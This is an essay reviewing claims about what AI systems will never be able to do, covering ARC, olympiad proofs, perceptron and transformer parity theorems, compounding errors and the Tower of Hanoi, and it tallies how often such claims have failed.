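In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some unstated change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers are little use. Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve patterns they have stored, and that making them bigger would not enable them to adapt to something new. In June 2024 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than a million dollars in prizes for progress on ARC, partly because they thought the field had stalled.

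| Version | What the solver must do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | GPT-3: 0% (2020). GPT-4o: 5% (2024). OpenAI's o3: 76%, or 88% with about 170 times the computing (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules that interact or depend on context | At launch, 0% for plain language models and single digits for reasoning models. Gemini 3 Deep Think: 85% (February 2026) |
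| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play small video games without instructions, discovering the rules and the goal | At launch, below 1% for leading models |

People could solve every game in the third version of Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark. Its score depends on how few moves a player makes compared with people, so a model can finish a game and still score very low. After o3's result on the first version, Chollet readily said the model could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. He also said o3 was not artificial general intelligence and pointed out easy puzzles it still failed.

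The "Alice in Wonderland" problem is simpler than any of these. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and has to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because she is a sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (*Alice in Wonderland*, 2024) made four versions with different small numbers and ran each 60 times per type of prompt. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother.

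The models could answer "How many girls are there in total?", which has the same answer as the original problem and needs the same sum, so the sum wasn't the obstacle. Telling them to think carefully didn't fix the failures. Neither did taking the most common of many answers, because that answer was wrong on the versions they did badly on. Nezhurina and colleagues reported "severe generic deficits in generalization and reasoning", with strong swings in performance even in o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two early models trained to reason at length before answering.

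They stated explicitly that they did not conclude the models lacked reasoning entirely, and when GPT-4 got the right answer, its working was usually right too. People who cited the puzzle as proof that language models can't reason were making a claim that the researchers had not made. A tester who used only the four-sisters version would have concluded that GPT-4 couldn't do the problem, even though it did well enough on the four-brothers version to seem to have mastered it.

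### Mathematics

The longest run of failures and reversals is in mathematics. In May 2024 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", as PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* reported. Models were already good at school problems with a numerical answer, but proofs are harder to fake because a grader reads every step.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, before the solutions could enter any training data. Experienced human judges marked each proof out of seven. All the models in the first round scored below 5% on average. Their proofs assumed what needed to be proved, dismissed hard steps as trivial and were nearly always presented as correct solutions. *Proof or Bluff?* concluded that current models were inadequate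 for rigorous mathematical reasoning. Within weeks, the researchers added Google's newly released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%.

In July 2025 the same research group ran publicly available models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The best scored 13 points out of 42, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. A few days later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both models had solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The organizers' graders marked Google's solutions, and former medalists marked OpenAI's. The group's finding was correct for public models, but within a week it no longer indicated what the leading companies could do.

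By the autumn of 2026, skeptics could no longer plausibly say that the models were just recombining familiar tricks, as they could when the evidence was Olympiad problems with known solutions. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

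In twenty months, AI went from failing a competition for teenagers to settling questions that had defeated professional mathematicians. Critics' objections have changed too. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve such problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

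### Did a different method succeed?

When a system exceeds a claimed ceiling, defenders of the claim often reply, sometimes rightly, that it wasn't the kind of system they meant because it had reasoning training, tools or a search program attached.

Chollet, who said that size alone would not enable language models to solve ARC, has the best case. GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC by itself, but in June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had it write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This reached about 50% on a public set of the puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model released in 2025 without reasoning training, scored only about 10%. Reasoning training and extra computing at the time of answering solved ARC instead. People who took Chollet's claim to mean that ARC would remain unsolved for years were wrong within six months of the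 prize announcement.

In mathematics, the reply works for 2024 but not for 2025. Google DeepMind's silver-medal result at the 2024 olympiad came from systems that searched for proofs in a formal language and took up to three days on some problems. The 2025 gold medals came from language models writing ordinary prose. Most of the models that had failed the USA olympiad that spring, including o1-pro and DeepSeek-R1, already had reasoning training. The later models had more and better training of the same general kind, so nobody can defend a claimed ceiling on "reasoning models" by saying that the later ones used a new method.

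The reply fails for the older cases. GPT-3 was a larger version of GPT-2 trained on more text, and Marcus had said that more size and more text would not be enough. The main differences between Lampinen's models and those that failed were their size and the use of a prompt. LeCun himself ruled out this reply by specifying a text-trained machine "as powerful as it could be".

Even a correct reply offers little reassurance about safety, because a limit on the bare model protects nobody if people can get around it with ordinary software. Greenblatt multiplied GPT-4o's score by ten without access to the model's internals, and an attacker can add a search program just as easily.

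### Does passing show understanding?

The other common reply is that a machine can pass a test without understanding anything. LeCun said in 2024 that "we're fooled by their fluency". Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which Bender and Koller built on, is that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because it defines every word only with other Chinese words. Harnad takes a milder view than LeCun in *Language Writ Large*, where he answers "no, but" to the question of whether language models understand, and separately asks how they perform so well.

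Separating performance from understanding is sensible. But if a model can perform remarkably without understanding, its lack of understanding doesn't predict what it will fail to do, and the reply becomes as untestable as Taube's claim about chess.

A more useful version of the claim predicts that a system without understanding will fail when the surface of a problem changes. This prediction held for the models of 2024 on the Alice puzzles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) collects similar results. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding procedure was the same. Models trained on "A is B" often couldn't infer "B is A", so they could name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. Some models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme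 and then failed to write one.

The same review also gives evidence for the other side. Models trained only on text arrange color words in a pattern that matches how people perceive colors. After a few examples of words such as "left" and "north" on a grid written out as text, GPT-3 seems to have had a structure for directions that matched the real one. So text does carry some of the structure of the world, and models learn it, but what they learned was fragile for a long time.

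Models have produced new mathematics, which is strong evidence against the idea that they only retrieve what they have stored. In 2024 LeCun said that language models could not plan for situations they had never encountered, and could only "regurgitate the template" from their training. But nobody had written down a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before a model produced one, so the model had no template to follow. One can still deny that the model understood its proof, in a sense of "understood" that has nothing to do with getting the proof right. That sense doesn't matter for a safety case, because a model that breaks into a power company's network does the same damage whether or not it understands what a power company is.

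### Looking at pictures

Models still struggle to see simple things reliably. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues found that four leading models averaged below 60% on tasks such as counting how often two lines cross. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six newer models on 85 questions that require looking back at the picture repeatedly, for example to count its separate regions. GPT-5.5 did best, with 10.6%, while Claude Fable 5, which is very strong at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. With only five questions per task and three people, the exact figures are rough, but no plausible error would close the gap. Newer versions of these models have come out since July.

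*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses. Its makers first checked that its 2,876 questions were easy for ordinary people and impossible to answer from the text alone. The second check matters because a model can often guess what a picture shows from the wording of the question, and older tests gave credit for such guesses.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026), gives the most detailed picture. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average of the five fell to 86%. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

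Occasional independent errors could explain the fall. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. Even a small error rate matters a great deal to anyone who relies on a model for thousands of questions. But unreliability is a poor basis for an inability argument, because an attacker who can try again needs the model to be right only once.

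Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. This is some reason to expect the weakness to last longer than the failures on ARC and in olympiad mathematics, where more reasoning was a large part of the solution. But it is no reason to think that better training on images would fail too.

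## Have mathematical proofs of limits held up better than expert judgement?

Most of the claimed limits so far rested on failed tests or on an expert's sense of what a method lacked. Some critics of neural networks instead had a mathematical proof that a certain kind of network cannot do a certain task. None of the theorems below has turned out to be wrong, but people drew wrong conclusions when they applied a theorem to machines outside its assumptions or treated a widely shared belief as proven.

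### Perceptrons

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) dealt with networks of threshold units. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The best-known example of its limits is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

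- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy all the inequalities, so no amount of training will find any that do.

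*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) shows a network that solves the problem by adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's output, and has a threshold of 0.5. One active input gives a total of 1, which turns the output on. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off.

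Researchers knew the limits of single-layer neural networks well before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. A 1961 review, quoted in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), used XOR to show these limits and noted that networks with several layers could compute any logical function.

The main theorems in *Perceptrons* were harder. They covered networks that do have an intermediate layer, as long as each unit in it takes input from only a limited number of points in the picture. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) sets out the proofs. One concerns parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd. Suppose the picture has n points and each intermediate unit takes input from at most k of them. Rearranging the points doesn't change the parity, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements still gives a working network. The total reaching the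 output unit then depends only on t, the number of active points, and is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. To compute parity, the total has to cross the threshold every time t goes up by one, which is n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n, which means some unit has to take input from the whole picture.

Researchers in the 1960s lacked a way to train networks with several adjustable layers. Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

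Near the end of their book, Minsky and Papert said they saw no reason to think that the virtues of the simple perceptron would carry over to many-layered networks. They had no theorem to support this view, and they invited others to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". David Block, who had worked on the perceptron project, complained in 1970 that they had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for "the final structure".

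Minsky and Papert's pessimistic judgement stood for sixteen years, until 1985, when Rumelhart and colleagues described the training procedure now called backpropagation. It works backward from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This requires units whose output changes smoothly, because a sharp threshold gives no indication of which way to adjust the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that they could not guarantee a solution to every solvable problem, but in practice they found one in virtually every case, and they called the earlier pessimism "misplaced".

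O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That is a little harsh, since Minsky and Papert labeled it as intuition and asked others to test it. In a later interview, Minsky still blamed a "false rumor" for the belief that neural networks had escaped the limits he and Papert found. He was right about the theorem, since no training method will let a network compute the parity of a large picture if it has a single intermediate layer and each unit in that layer receives only a few inputs. But the theorem doesn't cover networks with more layers, which can compute parity with the same kind of units by finding the parity of small groups of points and then combining the results layer by layer.

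### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Transformers have a similar history. A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text collect information from other positions. Each pass through the layers produces one token.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied whether a transformer can compute the parity of a string of bits. He first considered "hard" attention, in which each attention head gathers information only from the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that fixing a small share of the bits in the right way can draw every head's attention to them, so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length of the string. Parity depends on every bit, so the network must get some long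 strings wrong.

Transformers in everyday use have "soft" attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Hahn proved a weaker result for these. Changing one bit in a string of length n shifts the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the network's confidence in its answer falls toward chance as n grows. He could not rule out a network that was always right but barely confident.

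Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed such a network with two layers. The first layer averages the bits to find what fraction of them are 1s, which gives the number of 1s, k. The second tests whether position k is even or odd. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, then proved that two layers is the minimum. They counted how many single-bit changes would alter the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity this average is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer, but for a one-layer transformer it grows hardly faster than √n. The two-layer designs rely on features that practical models lack, so Kozachinskiy and colleagues also built a four-layer transformer that computes parity without those features.

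So Hahn's theorem about hard attention is true, but anyone who took it to mean that transformers can't compute parity was mistaken.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a broader limit under more realistic assumptions. They allowed soft attention and assumed only that the network does its arithmetic with about log n bits of precision on an input of n tokens. A threshold circuit of constant depth can then reproduce anything the transformer does in one pass. The circuit's gates closely resemble Minsky and Papert's threshold units. There can be many gates, but the number of layers stays fixed however long the input gets. TC⁰ is complexity theorists' name for the set of problems these circuits can solve.

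If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the set of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, then no such transformer can reliably solve large systems of linear equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out that the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and that their model does not cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output. They also speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and that this might be an inherent weakness of building ever larger models.

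### Writing out the steps

Chatbots routinely use their own earlier output as input. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering (a "chain of thought"), it makes a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens produced by earlier passes.

For parity, it is enough to keep a running answer. Given the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, the model writes:

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0

Each digit the model writes is the parity of the string up to that point, and the last digit is the answer. To write the next digit, the model needs only the previous digit and the next bit of the string, which it combines with XOR, the function that takes one hidden unit. Hahn's theorem still holds for every pass, but no pass has to compute the parity of a long string.

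Parity is inside TC⁰, so Merrill and Sabharwal's limit never excluded it. Most researchers believe that keeping track of the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles is outside TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can do this if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, because it can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle.

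*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much more transformers can compute when they write different amounts of intermediate text before answering. The table combines these results with later ones from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). Some rows assume an idealized form of attention.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
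|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute, including parity and the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

These results concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point to experimental evidence that transformers need written steps even for parity and multiplication, which in theory they could do in one pass. They also proved minimum numbers of steps for several problems under hard attention. So a limit remains, but it is now on how few steps a model can use to solve a problem. A safety argument could use the one-pass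 theorems only if something stopped the model from writing out its steps.

### Do errors compound?

Long outputs raise a different worry, which LeCun made popular in 2023. Suppose that a model makes a fatal error at each step with probability e, independently of the other steps. The chance that it completes N steps correctly is then:

P(success) = (1 − e)^N

With an error rate of 1% per step, the model completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time but almost never completes 10,000. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time are doomed to go wrong on long tasks.

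The formula is correct, and it describes some real data well. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied it to results from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, where length is the time a person needs. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, it has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that length was 59 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% success rate at about 19 minutes, and METR measured 15, which is within the margin of error. The model predicts a 99% success rate only for tasks under a minute.

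But the same data undermine the forecast, because the length of task that the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. The error rate e applies to one model at one time, and the formula allows it to fall.

The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues argue in *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) that only 5–10% of tokens involve a real decision and that the context nearly determines the rest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk and the other 950 carry a risk of one in 100,000. The chance of a correct output is then 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.99999⁹⁵⁰, or about 60%, compared with one in 23,000 if all 1,000 tokens carried a 1% risk. This calculation is simple arithmetic, but their wider theory depends on assumptions that nobody has measured directly.

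The weakest assumption is that a mistake can't be corrected. People's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate would imply. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but they managed over 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he notes that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

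### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for d disks takes 2^d − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. The rule for choosing each move stays simple as disks are added, which makes the puzzle a convenient test of whether a solver can carry out many steps accurately.

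In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on this puzzle and three others. The models handled small stacks well, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten disks. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed completely, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

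Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written partly as a joke, with an AI model as co-author. Its best point was that the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not solving some larger versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat, even though those versions have no solution. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space for the Tower of Hanoi. This is less convincing at ten disks, because 1,023 moves at about ten tokens each would use roughly 10,000 of the 64,000 tokens allowed. However, models sometimes stopped listing moves and described the pattern instead, so they may still have understood the puzzle even though they didn't finish it. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves, models got it right for fifteen disks.

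The compounding formula could also explain the sudden drop in the Tower of Hanoi. A model with a 0.5% chance of error on each move would solve seven disks on 53% of attempts and ten disks on 0.6%. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model is no worse at choosing each move. Compounding can't explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within the first few moves of some river crossings. Still, the Tower of Hanoi drop was poor evidence of a barrier to reasoning.

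Five months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the puzzle with twenty disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call gave the model the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The software sampled each move several times, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it led every other by a set number of votes.

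The mathematics is that of a gambler who plays until he is k games ahead or k games behind. If each vote is right with probability p, and even if all the wrong votes agree with each other, the chance of accepting a wrong move is:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million, and the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 99%. This takes only about four calls per move. Without voting, the chance of getting every move right would be about 1 in 10^4,577. Each extra vote in the required lead, k, makes errors about 99 times rarer, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

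The compounding formula still applies to the error rate after voting, but this result contradicts the conclusion that long tasks are hopeless. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could plan a million moves, because people had supplied the rule and divided the task into steps. Voting also works only if the model usually gets each step right and its errors are mostly independent, because more votes won't correct a mistake it makes every time.

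### Is human-like AI intractable to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made the most ambitious claim of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argued that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning with any realistic amount of computing, and offered a proof.

One proof concerns a hypothetical engineer who can draw as many examples as needed of situations and how people behave in them. The engineer has to find a program, below some maximum size, that behaves as a person might in new situations. The program only has to beat random guessing by a non-negligible margin. Even so, an efficient method for finding such programs would also solve a learning problem known to be NP-hard. Almost all complexity theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, even one that uses randomness. If so, no such method exists, and the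 resources the engineer needs will grow explosively with the complexity of the situations.

Michael Guerzhoy challenged this proof about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objecting that it depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviors, including patterns constructed to be as hard as possible. But a machine learning system has to learn only the pattern that people actually produce. Guerzhoy argued that a valid proof would have to specify what is special about human behavior and account for the fact that particular learning methods suit particular kinds of data.

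This objection seems decisive. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would work just as well if "human behavior" were replaced with "the correct labels for photographs of animals", and machines learned to label photographs years ago. How hard a problem is in the worst case is often a poor guide to how hard it is in the cases that come up. Checking whether a logical formula has a solution was the first problem proved NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use software to do it for formulas with millions of variables when they verify chip designs.

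The theorem about arbitrary data may well be sound, but the claim about human-like AI also requires human behavior to be as hard to learn as the worst case, which van Rooij and colleagues did not prove.

### Proved bounds and believed ones

An unproved limit can turn out to be false, as happened with multiplication. The method taught at school takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, conjectured that no method could be substantially faster. He presented the conjecture at a seminar in Moscow in 1960, and within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had found a method that takes about n^1.58 steps.

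In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in close to n log n steps, and conjectured that no method could do better than n log n. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in 2019. In the same year, *Lower Bounds for Multiplication via Network Coding*, by Afshani, Freksen and colleagues, proved that circuits for multiplication need about n log n gates if an unproved conjecture about sending data through networks is true.

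On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In a note on the algorithm, Harvey (October 2026) wrote that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. The algorithm showed that this belief, which had lasted 55 years, was wrong, although the improvement is far too small to matter in practice.

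Some limits on transformers also depend on an unproven belief. Hahn's result for hard attention and the two-layer minimum for parity are unconditional, but the claim that a transformer can't solve large systems of linear equations in one pass holds only if TC⁰ is smaller than P. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that this was still an open question. There is more reason to believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P than there was to believe in n log n. If the two were equal, a circuit with a fixed number of layers could do any calculation that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, however many sequential steps it seemed to need.

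## How often have ceiling claims failed?

Fourteen of the claims discussed so far were ceiling claims about AI or have often been mistaken for them. The table leaves out theorems, the conjectures about multiplication (which concern algorithms in general), and forecasts with a time frame, such as Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus share a row on translation because Dreyfus relied on Bar-Hillel's argument.

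| Claim | Scope | Outcome | Years until a machine did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel (1960), then Dreyfus: no program will match a human translator | Any program on a digital computer | Refuted for three language pairs, 2024 | 64 |
| Taube (1960): machines cannot play chess | Every machine | Untestable | – |
| Dreyfus (1965): chess will yield "to only a small extent" | Any program on a digital computer | Refuted, 1997 | 32 |
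| Minsky and Papert (1969): extending the perceptron to many layers is "sterile" | Many-layered networks | Refuted, 1985 | 16 |
| Levy and Murnane (2004): it is hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn across traffic | Hand-written rules | Overtaken, 2020 | 16 |
| Marcus (2020): more text and more size will not give language models common sense | Larger models of GPT-2's kind | Undecided, though later models got most of his examples right | 2, for the examples |
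| Bender and Koller (2020): a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning | Systems trained on form alone | Untestable | – |
| Lakretz and colleagues (2021): transformers fall short on nested grammar | Transformers | Refuted, 2022 | 1 |
| LeCun (2022): a text-trained model will never learn that objects move with the table | Text-trained models of any size | Refuted, 2022 | Under 1 |
| LeCun (2023): models that write one token at a time will go wrong on long tasks | Such models by themselves | Overtaken, 2025, by software that took votes | 2 |
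| LeCun (2024): language models cannot reason | Language models | Refuted, 2025 | 1 |
| Chollet (2024): size alone will not let language models solve new puzzles | Larger models without other changes | Overtaken, 2024 | Under 1 |
| LeCun (2024): a language model cannot plan the muscle movements for leaving a chair | Language models | Undecided | – |
| Van Rooij and colleagues (2024): machine learning cannot produce human-like AI with realistic computing | All machine learning | Undecided | – |

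Two of the fourteen claims are untestable. A strict rule counts only the refuted claims as failures, which gives six out of the remaining twelve. A loose rule gives ten out of twelve. It adds the three overtaken claims, and also Marcus's, because later models got most of his examples right.

The twelve claims all became well known, many because they failed, so they are not a random sample. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of ceiling claims and their outcomes. The nearest thing is a survey, *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which searched nearly 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and found 14,648 that discuss limitations of large language models. It sorted these by topic (reasoning was the most studied), not by whether later models still had the limitation.

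### Which claims people remember

People list refuted claims about what machines will never do because they make good stories. They have even included Taube's remark about chess, though no game could refute it. A claim that has held for sixty years gives people little to write about.

Under the loose rule, ten of the twelve testable claims in the table failed. If people are five times as likely to remember a claim that failed as one that didn't, the true failure rate is a half. If they are ten times as likely, it is a third. Nobody has measured this ratio, so the table can't rule out either rate.

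The record is also biased in the other direction, at least for less famous claims, because a model's reported failure may never be retested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, observed that researchers are likely to deliberately repeat a success on the next generation of models, but not a failure. Some claimed limits have probably disappeared without anyone noticing, so they never reach a list of refuted claims.

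### Claims that have not failed yet

Counting the undecided claims as successes would be a mistake, because they may still fail. Statisticians call such observations censored. Patients who are still alive when a medical study ends are censored in the same way, since the study can't show how long they will live. At the end of 1996, a reviewer of the claims in the table would have found three testable ones, of which only Minsky and Papert's had failed. Deep Blue refuted another within a year, and the third, Bar-Hillel's, lasted until 2024.

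The same problem affects the last column. The failed claims from before 2005 lasted between 16 and 64 years, whereas those made since 2020 lasted two years at most. Progress has certainly sped up, but a claim made in 2022 has had only four years to fail, so any recent claim that has already failed must have failed quickly. Any claims from 2024 that will last thirty years are still among the undecided ones.

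A refutation can also turn out to be mistaken. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not guarantee systematicity, the property that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported a network that seemed to meet this challenge, and a reviewer that year might well have marked the claim refuted after 35 years. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) retested the best-performing version of the network, which they had reported as perfectly systematic. The network failed on the original task, and small changes to the training data produced networks that were plainly unsystematic. The table could contain similar mistakes, most likely among the recent entries.

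### How wording moves the count

Three of the claims were more cautious than their reputations suggest. Minsky and Papert called their view an intuition, Levy and Murnane said only that something was hard to imagine, and Lakretz and colleagues described a shortcoming without calling it permanent. Without those three, the strict count is four out of nine and the loose count is seven out of nine.

Three of the proved limits concern parity: Minsky and Papert's theorem, Hahn's result for hard attention and the two-layer minimum for transformers. All three still hold, so adding them lowers the strict failure rate to six out of fifteen. But machines the theorems don't cover can compute parity easily, so the loose rate rises to thirteen out of fifteen.

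Some grades depend on what a claimant meant. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer running hand-written rules. If so, the success of neural networks at translation doesn't refute his claim about it. His claim about chess would still be wrong, because Deep Blue ran mostly on hand-written rules.

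Even a claim labeled "untestable" can sometimes yield testable predictions. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a person following written instructions could answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and that the same would be true of a computer. His argument puts no limit on what a computer can do. But Armstrong and colleagues drew three testable predictions from the intuitions behind it, including one that programs built from labeled symbols would fail, and judged that two of the three had come true. They warned that a reviewer who does this can easily strengthen or weaken an argument to favor their own side.

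Measured accuracy also depends on who grades the predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 in a book published ten years earlier, and a review he commissioned marked 102 out of 108 correct. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them. Of the volunteers' assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true".

### How much can twelve cases show?

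Suppose for a moment that the twelve testable claims were a fair sample. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of how likely the next claim is to fail. If s out of n claims have failed, then:

P(next claim fails) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. The same assumption gives a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability.

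| Rule | Failures | Laplace's estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 of 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| Loose | 10 of 12 | 79% | 55% to 95% |

A dozen cases are too few to tell whether a quarter of ceiling claims fail or three quarters do. Ten times as many cases, with the same strict split, would narrow the range for the failure rate to about 41% to 59%.

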